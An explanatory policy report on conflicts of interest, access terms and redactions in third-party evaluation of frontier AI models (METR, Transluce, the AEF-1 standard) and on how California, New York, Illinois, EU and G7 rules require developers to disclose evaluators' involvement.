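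Board seats can tie evaluators to one another as well as to developers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the example of Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. This is not evidence that either organisation has got anything wrong, but if two evaluators share advisers, their agreement on a result is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

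Friendships are harder to list than formal affiliations. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this admission and praises its candour, but thinks it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

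### How the terms can shift a finding

A developer can influence a result just by choosing the evaluator. Suppose five honest evaluators, using different but defensible methods, would estimate that a model gives dangerous answers 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% of the time. A developer that knows their methods can hire the first and get 2% instead of the average of 4%, without anyone acting dishonestly. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

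Developers also decide how much an evaluator can see. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that black-box access, in which testers can only send prompts and read the answers, is not enough for many rigorous audits. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, similarly argues in response to draft EU rules that access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and to the computers running it can reveal risks that black-box tests miss.

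Access to documents can matter as much as access to the model. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both "less than two" and "roughly two" describe 1.97 accurately, but they give readers different impressions.

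In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of Anthropic's report would have had much less evidence for this disagreement.

The length of access affects how much material an evaluator can review. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that for its later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. That is more than half a year of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing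 power, headcount and AI use.

Evaluators with longer access may grow too comfortable with the people they are assessing, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators. The paper also discusses security measures such as company-managed devices and logs of evaluators' activity, and warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine the assessment.

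Confidentiality can prevent readers from seeing the evidence behind an evaluation's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. The public received METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and its warning that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, but not enough evidence to make an independent estimate.

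A right to block publication can bias the public record even if every report is honest. If evaluators write ten reports and a developer blocks the three unfavourable ones, the public sees only seven favourable reports. A right to withdraw silently can have the same effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each could have left the exercise silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left.

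The terms of outside evaluations can vary greatly within a year, even for the same evaluator. METR (2026) explains in its note on Mythos 5.1 that it drafted the summary and Anthropic could then review and edit it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

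| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Four companies' most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information | Withdraw silently; redact or anonymise its information; not block the report |
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | The model for ten business days; benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit the summary, subject to METR's final approval |
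| Review of misalignment risks, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Redact or veto |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Redact non-public information, but METR could say that it had |

"METR reviewed it" could describe any of these, so the phrase tells a reader very little without the terms.

### What AEF-1 requires

The main attempt to standardise these disclosures is AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists AEF-1's authors, including Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR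 and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard for judging evaluators, which is common in young professions but is a reason to look closely at what they left out.

According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the standard covers independence, access and transparency. Its rules on independence and conflicts of interest include:

- *Control* (section 2.2). The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
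- *A policy* (section 2.3). The evaluator must publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations.
- *Disclosure* (section 2.4). The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist asks about particular ties, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator must also disclose any stake that a competitor owns in it.

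Transluce's own policy, written to meet section 2.3, requires staff, board members and some contractors to report potential conflicts before they carry out or oversee an evaluation. Transluce may then remove them from the work or have others check it more closely. It must remove anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependent.

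The Forum's clearest statement on contingent pay is in its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which says that evaluators should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on what they find. This rule would allow a flat fee of $100,000, but not a fee of $60,000 with another $40,000 if the developer can release the model on time.

### A founder who left a developer a year ago

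In a hypothetical case, the developer Northlight chooses an evaluator called Plumb to test its next model. Plumb's founder, Vera, left Northlight a year ago and still owns some of its shares. Her brother works on Northlight's safety team, her old manager has said she can have her job back, and Plumb's largest donor is an early investor in Northlight.

Plumb could meet section 2.2, because Northlight neither owns nor runs it. It would need to publish a conflict-of-interest policy to meet section 2.3. Vera would have to disclose her shares, and under a policy like Transluce's she would have to step aside if they were worth a significant amount. But she could truthfully tick "no" on the employment question in the checklist, which has no specific question about the job offer, her brother or the donor's investment.

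In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the standard for gaps of this kind. He wrote this post after people involved with the Forum answered his first one by pointing him to AEF-1. He mentions no other reply from them.

### Recent jobs and job offers

Bak-Coleman objects that the employment question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, considers competing interests relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. Under that rule, Vera would have to disclose her old job for another three years.

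He also names real cases. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits his previous job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI, is listed as a contributor on its GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. One evaluator on METR's autumn study of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but METR still answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment.

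Bak-Coleman's point is that the answer was correct. But his evidence for the job discussions is a link to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have volunteered what the checklist didn't ask. Section 2.4 already covers such cases, because it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, and a job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly one. The gap in the checklist still matters because busy people tend to answer only what they are asked. The Forum could close most of it by asking about the past four years and about any current job discussions.

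METR's policy is broader than the checklist. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Vera's job offer would surely count under this test. Her old job probably would too, at least if she had worked on the safeguards Plumb was testing.

### Relatives, rivals and donors

The standard does cover shares owned directly by a spouse, equivalent partner or dependent. Bak-Coleman objects that this leaves out other relatives, friends and colleagues. In his satirical example, an evaluator gives his shares to his sister, who still works at the company, and no specific question on the checklist covers this. Vera could do the same with her brother. The general duty to disclose would again apply, but she would have to decide that a sibling counts. It would be simple to ask about close relatives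 who work for the developer, but much harder to ask about friends, because in a small field almost everyone would have to answer yes.

Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI announced the AI company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Any bias from the investment would probably make the findings harsher on OpenAI, which is a reason to check Goodfire's criticisms as carefully as its favorable findings.

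Evaluators can also have indirect ties to AI companies through their donors' investments. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators. He anticipates the objection that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, but he argues that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions because the public has to find the evaluators credible. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the inspectors.

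He is right that AEF-1's members can leave readers uninformed here. Even Transluce, whose policy is to report the share of its revenue that comes from developers' employees, doesn't have to identify donors who merely invest in developers. But a donor's stake is weaker evidence of bias than an evaluator's own. Plumb's donor would have to want a favourable result, let Plumb know this and be important enough for Plumb to care. A sentence naming the donor and the investment would let readers judge how likely that is.

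### The wish to be invited back

No disclosure rule can remove an evaluator's hope of getting access to the next model. If Plumb criticises Northlight too harshly, Northlight can choose another evaluator next year without giving a reason. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this incentive. It affects even evaluators with no shares, relatives or former jobs at the company.

METR is unusually open in the Frontier Risk Report about its dependence on strong relationships with companies, which it says affected both the design of the exercise and some smaller judgements. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is usually good practice,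 but readers would want to know whether it also dropped weak claims that flattered the companies.

Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models may also face legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal safe harbour. A contract can help with both this risk and the risk of losing access. For example, Northlight could agree to give Plumb access to its next three models whatever Plumb found, and promise not to sue over research done in good faith.

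### Whether strict rules would leave enough testers

Stricter rules could exclude many of the people best able to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists several uses for outside assessments, including confirming a developer's claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing the developer's expertise. Someone who has just left a rival laboratory may have the most expertise but be among the least independent candidates. The science is also unsettled, Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, so a newcomer can't simply follow an established procedure.

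Suppose 200 people outside the developers have the skill to test a frontier model. If 120 of them worked for a developer within the past four years, and another 30 have a close relative at one, banning both groups from outside evaluations would leave 50. Banning all former employees, however long ago they left, would exclude Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, and Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Both used to work on policy at OpenAI.

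This is a good argument against bans but not against disclosure, because requiring everyone to declare such ties would keep all 200 people and tell readers about the 150 who have them. The *PNAS* rule that Bak-Coleman cites is a disclosure rule. In another of his examples, two American heart associations compromise by letting a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Plumb could likewise let Vera suggest weak points to test, while colleagues without ties to Northlight grade the answers and write the conclusions.

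Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A strict rule on shares would exclude far fewer people than one on past jobs, because people can sell their shares but can't change their work history.

### The letter on embedded evaluators

These questions became more urgent in September 2026, when AI companies' leaders began calling for evaluators to work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes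 place inside banks.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, responds to public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella. More than 100 people had signed it at publication, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Transluce now counts more than 200 signatories. Some of them lead evaluation organisations that could gain work and influence from the proposal, though the letter lists their affiliations.

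The signatories want all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators, under at least five conditions:

- *Independence*: Evaluators have full editorial control, disclose and mitigate conflicts, and do no other significant business with AI companies. Those companies don't own or govern them.
- *Different views*: Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with staff.
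- *Transparency*: Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect specified interests, such as security, privacy and critical intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
- *Protection from retaliation*: Evaluators keep their funding, and have reasonable protection from lawsuits, even if their findings are unflattering.
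- *Access*: Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments would see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Some of this was not yet standard practice. Anthropic still had a veto over the misalignment review published in October, under an agreement that predated its new arrangements. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but having one conflicts with the letter's demand for full editorial control. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future agreements to have different terms.

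On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware and workspace, and Anthropic had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. These details cover much of what readers need to know about the conditions on access and the evaluators' freedom to publish different views. For a large consultancy, readers would also need to know what other business it does with the developer.

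Anthropic argues that evaluators with deep access can hold it accountable for decisions whose evidence it can't publish because the evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. METR's November study shows the limits of this accountability. Readers learned that more than half of the most informative evidence was missing, and METR gave them a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. They had to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

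Gyges's more basic objection is that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei's comparison with banking is weak here, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Employee-like access can help an evaluator find a problem, but it doesn't give the evaluator the power to make the company fix it, or even a right to keep that access.

### The dispute over effective altruism

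Some critics object to evaluators' beliefs and social circles more than to their contracts. On the day the Forum published its letter, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some of the movement's largest donors give heavily to work on AI risk.

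*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) is one such attack, by the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship. The group describes AI evaluators as a partisan class that claims to care only about safety, and sees them as successors to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation. It criticises METR because METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, and because METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the US government.

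Bak-Coleman also objects to effective altruism's money and the movement of staff between its charities, evaluators and AI companies. But while the Foundation worries that evaluators will use safety as a pretext to control the companies, Bak-Coleman and Gyges worry that evaluators are too close to the companies to restrain them. Both kinds of bias are possible, since someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may look hardest for alarming behaviour, and someone with friends at Anthropic may give the company the benefit of the doubt.

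An evaluator's beliefs about AI can affect which dangers it looks for and how it words an ambiguous result. It is much harder to see how a view on immigration would change a model's test score. METR's November review offers a little evidence that METR is neither alarmist nor captive to Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, which an alarmist might have disputed, but it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which a captive evaluator might have avoided. One review can't settle the matter, especially when the public hasn't seen all the evidence.

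Requiring evaluators to declare whether they are effective altruists would not work well, since many people agree with some of the movement's ideas without calling themselves members. Grants, past jobs and board seats are better disclosures because outsiders can check them.

### Notes that readers can use

Good disclosures can be short. METR's note on Mythos 5.1 explains in three sentences that the agreement was unpaid, that Anthropic could edit the text and that METR approved the final version. Jurkovic and colleagues are equally clear in their review about the veto, the lack of redactions and the small changes they made after Anthropic's feedback. They also call their review "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only the internal risk report, a description that should keep readers from mistaking it for a full audit.

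Plumb could cover nearly everything in a paragraph:

"Northlight chose us and paid a fixed fee of $80,000. We had the final model for three weeks, without access to its weights. Northlight could correct errors and remove trade secrets but could not block this report. Northlight removed one chart, which supported our second finding. Our founder worked at Northlight until last December, owns shares in it and has an informal offer to return. Her brother works on its safety team. She suggested tests but did not grade answers or write conclusions. Our largest donor is an investor in Northlight."

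Northlight should print the same note beside Plumb's results in its system card.

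## What laws and codes require developers to publish

Northlight could leave Plumb's note out of its system card without breaking any of the three American state laws on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish summaries of their safety tests, but developers only have to disclose "the extent to which" outside evaluators were involved. Illinois will require them to disclose more about auditors from 2028. Europe requires more disclosure about evaluators, though mostly in confidence.

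### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its full text, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

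Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic contents are undemanding: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
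- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to follow its safety framework

A system card that contains this information is enough. The law encourages developers to disclose more but doesn't oblige them to.

The definition of catastrophic risk determines much of a report's framing. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A report could therefore comply without covering bias, privacy or pollution.

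The law also sets a baseline by excluding the risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount information that a search engine would find on ordinary websites, but not information available only from an older AI model.

The clause on evaluators is easy to satisfy. Northlight could write "An outside organisation tested the model for three weeks" without naming Plumb or mentioning its fee, its founder's shares or the chart that Northlight removed. Northlight could also comply without using an outside evaluator. A large developer's published safety framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess risks, but the law sets no minimum for their use.

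Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe and justify each redaction, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. These rules may seldom apply to test results, because the law requires only summaries of them, and a developer can leave a detail out of a summary without having to explain the omission as a redaction.

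Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these summaries or incident reports through a public records request. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual report on incidents, without naming the companies.

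A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the law sets no such penalty for them.

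### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an extensive amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had objected that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail. The amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and brought the law close to California's.

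The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same contents for a transparency report as SB 53, including the clause on third-party evaluators, and allows redactions on the same grounds. But it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and it sets a higher maximum penalty, $3 million for repeat violations. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

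Large developers in New York must also tell the state who owns them. A private company has to list everyone who holds at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. This filing could help a regulator discover that an evaluator's main donor is also a major investor in the developer, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check for this.

Illinois has gone further than either state with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin a year later.

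The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes beyond California's rules on transparency reports in two ways. Large developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims easier to verify. They must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

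The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make it read them on site or restrict note-taking. Its report has to list:

- the people who worked on the audit
- their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them
- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- any material failures to comply, with the reasons for them

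The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state also receives the redacted copy. When the state asks for access to the report, the developer can still make the permitted redactions, so regulators may see no more of it than the public does.

If Plumb were Northlight's auditor, its report would probably have to mention Vera's shares, her job offer and her brother, because the law covers "any conflicts of interest" of the people involved. But Plumb tests a model rather than auditing whether a developer follows the rules, and for evaluators of that kind, Illinois requires no more than California does. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

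Illinois's maximum penalties match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Europe's code of practice and the G7 framework

The EU's AI Act requires developers to send most of their disclosures to regulators, while California's law makes them public, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which sets out how to meet the Act's mandatory requirements. The Code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

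Developers send a detailed Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer has to explain how it ran and scored its evaluations, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where relevant, how people performed on the same tasks. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model, and a description of how it modelled the risks. This is much of the information listed in STREAM, but it goes to a regulator.

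Signatories also have to involve independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or they can't find anyone qualified. In the Model Report, signatories explain why they chose the evaluators, describe the access and resources the evaluators had, and attach or link to any available reports from them.

The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Other parts of the Act and the Code also give regulators more information than the public. For example, developers must publish a summary of their training data, but they keep other details, such as the energy used for training, ready for regulators.

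Europe's fines are far larger than the American ones. They can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The G7 countries' reporting framework is voluntary, so it carries no fines. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched it in February 2025 to track how companies apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Participants answer a questionnaire about how they identify and test for risks, whether they use outside experts and how people can report vulnerabilities. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify them. Because the questions are about a company's general practices, it can answer honestly without revealing anything about how it tested a particular model.

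### What each instrument requires

In the table, "asked in public" marks the G7 framework's voluntary questions. The Illinois requirements listed apply from 2028, and developers may redact the audit details.

| Disclosure | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code | G7/OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Absent, beyond a public summary of assessments | Absent for model tests; required in public for audits | Required in confidence | Asked in public, in general terms |
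| Assumptions and threat models | Absent, though the approach to risk thresholds is required in public | Same as California | Required in confidence | Asked in public, in general terms |
| Evaluator identity | Absent | Absent for evaluators; required in public for audit staff | Required in confidence | Absent |
| Evaluator funding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Conflicts of interest | Absent | Absent for evaluators; required in public for audit staff | Absent | Absent |
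| Access terms | Absent | Absent for evaluators; required in public for auditors | Required in confidence | Absent |
| Route for objections | Contact method required in public; duty to answer absent | Same as California | Required in public for copyright complaints; otherwise absent | Asked in public, for reports of risks and vulnerabilities |

None of these laws or codes requires anyone to publish what an evaluator earned or who paid it. Illinois restricts auditors' financial ties, but an auditor that gets 90% of its income from one developer could comply without disclosing the figure, unless the auditor considers that dependence a conflict of interest.

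The gaps exist partly because the state laws mostly turned existing practice into a legal minimum. California's legislators observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law specified the subjects a report must cover and let developers decide how much detail to give. Developers were used to publishing results, but they had no common practice for describing evaluators' contracts.

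Another reason is that lawmakers need rules about auditors only if they require audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis of the bill that the 2030 date would give the new profession time to grow. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. They also had a recent veto to consider. Governor Gavin Newsom had rejected SB 1047, a 2024 bill that required annual third-party audits, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

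In Europe, the Code can call for more detail in reports to the AI Office than in published ones, mainly because developers can give the regulator information that they wouldn't want competitors or attackers to see. But a researcher who wants to repeat a test, or a hospital deciding whether to use a model, benefits little from a report that only the regulator can read.

### Choices in carrying out SB 53

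SB 53 is so general that it leaves many decisions to the officials who apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as an attempt to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify their claims. The report identifies three early choices that will shape the results.

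From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which companies the state's law covers. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check this. A definition based on computing power is hard for outsiders to check, since they usually have to estimate how much a developer used.

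SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its safety framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference matters because the attorney general can enforce a specific commitment, such as three weeks of outside testing before every release, but a developer can hardly violate a commitment to test only "as appropriate".

Officials must also decide how to sort incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The legal definition of a critical safety incident is narrow in places. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

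The report's own list of contributors discloses affiliations well. Its footnotes show that one member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, and that a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. Readers can consider these moves when they weigh the report's recommendations on how much to trust companies or what powers the Office should have.

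### The Californian bills on outside auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to join a public register from 2029 and meet standards of independence and transparency. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to be audited. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system that requires more audits.

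On 18 November, California published recommendations for much stronger rules. Under these, the state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would rewrite SB 53 to place outside evaluators inside major AI companies. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also cover more companies and extend the rules to model development. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says it would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as Europe's, and strengthen enforcement. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects its drafters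 to fix some technical problems.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, among the bill's sponsors, and Mowshowitz says the state's attorney general is also a sponsor. A companion bill, SB 27, would go beyond disclosure and limit the computing power developers may devote to AI research.

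Both bills are only proposals. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a bill that passes in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. Legislators can make it apply sooner with a two-thirds vote. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft with which Congress could block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though nobody has formally introduced it yet.

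### The case for requiring more

When disclosure is voluntary, candid developers can be at a disadvantage. Suppose Northlight prints Plumb's note in full, while a rival with similar ties writes only "independently evaluated". Kesselheim's experiment with doctors suggests that readers will trust the rival more. A law requiring both developers to disclose these ties would remove Northlight's disadvantage.

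Disclosure without verification also leaves the developer in control of the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the warning in California's expert report that "transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expects that without required third-party checks, the state will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. This seems likely, since an official who reads a summary can notice a missing heading but not a badly run test. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also found that SB 53 was only partly or vaguely aligned with the ten governance principles the analysis considered.

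Auditors can also examine information that nobody should publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving them deep and secure access to it, and having them grade their conclusions by how much a reader must take on trust to accept them. It calls these grades AI Assurance Levels. The public wouldn't see the secret evidence but would at least know how thoroughly the auditors had examined it.

### The case against

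The cost of audits is a fair objection for small companies but a weak one for the largest. If a thorough audit cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.6% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and 0.03% for one that takes in $10 billion. The revenue thresholds in the state laws already exempt smaller companies from the most expensive duties. Legislators who want to cover more companies have to justify the extra cost, and there may also be too few qualified auditors.

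Companies face further costs if every state writes its own rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine sees three largely harmonised laws that amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's view is more accurate for transparency reports, because the laws require almost word for word the same contents. The laws do differ on audits, ownership filings and incident deadlines.

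President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. OpenAI would also prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, but it called California's audit laws a step in the right direction. A single federal rule would save companies money, which is a reason to regulate federally but not a reason for developers to disclose less.

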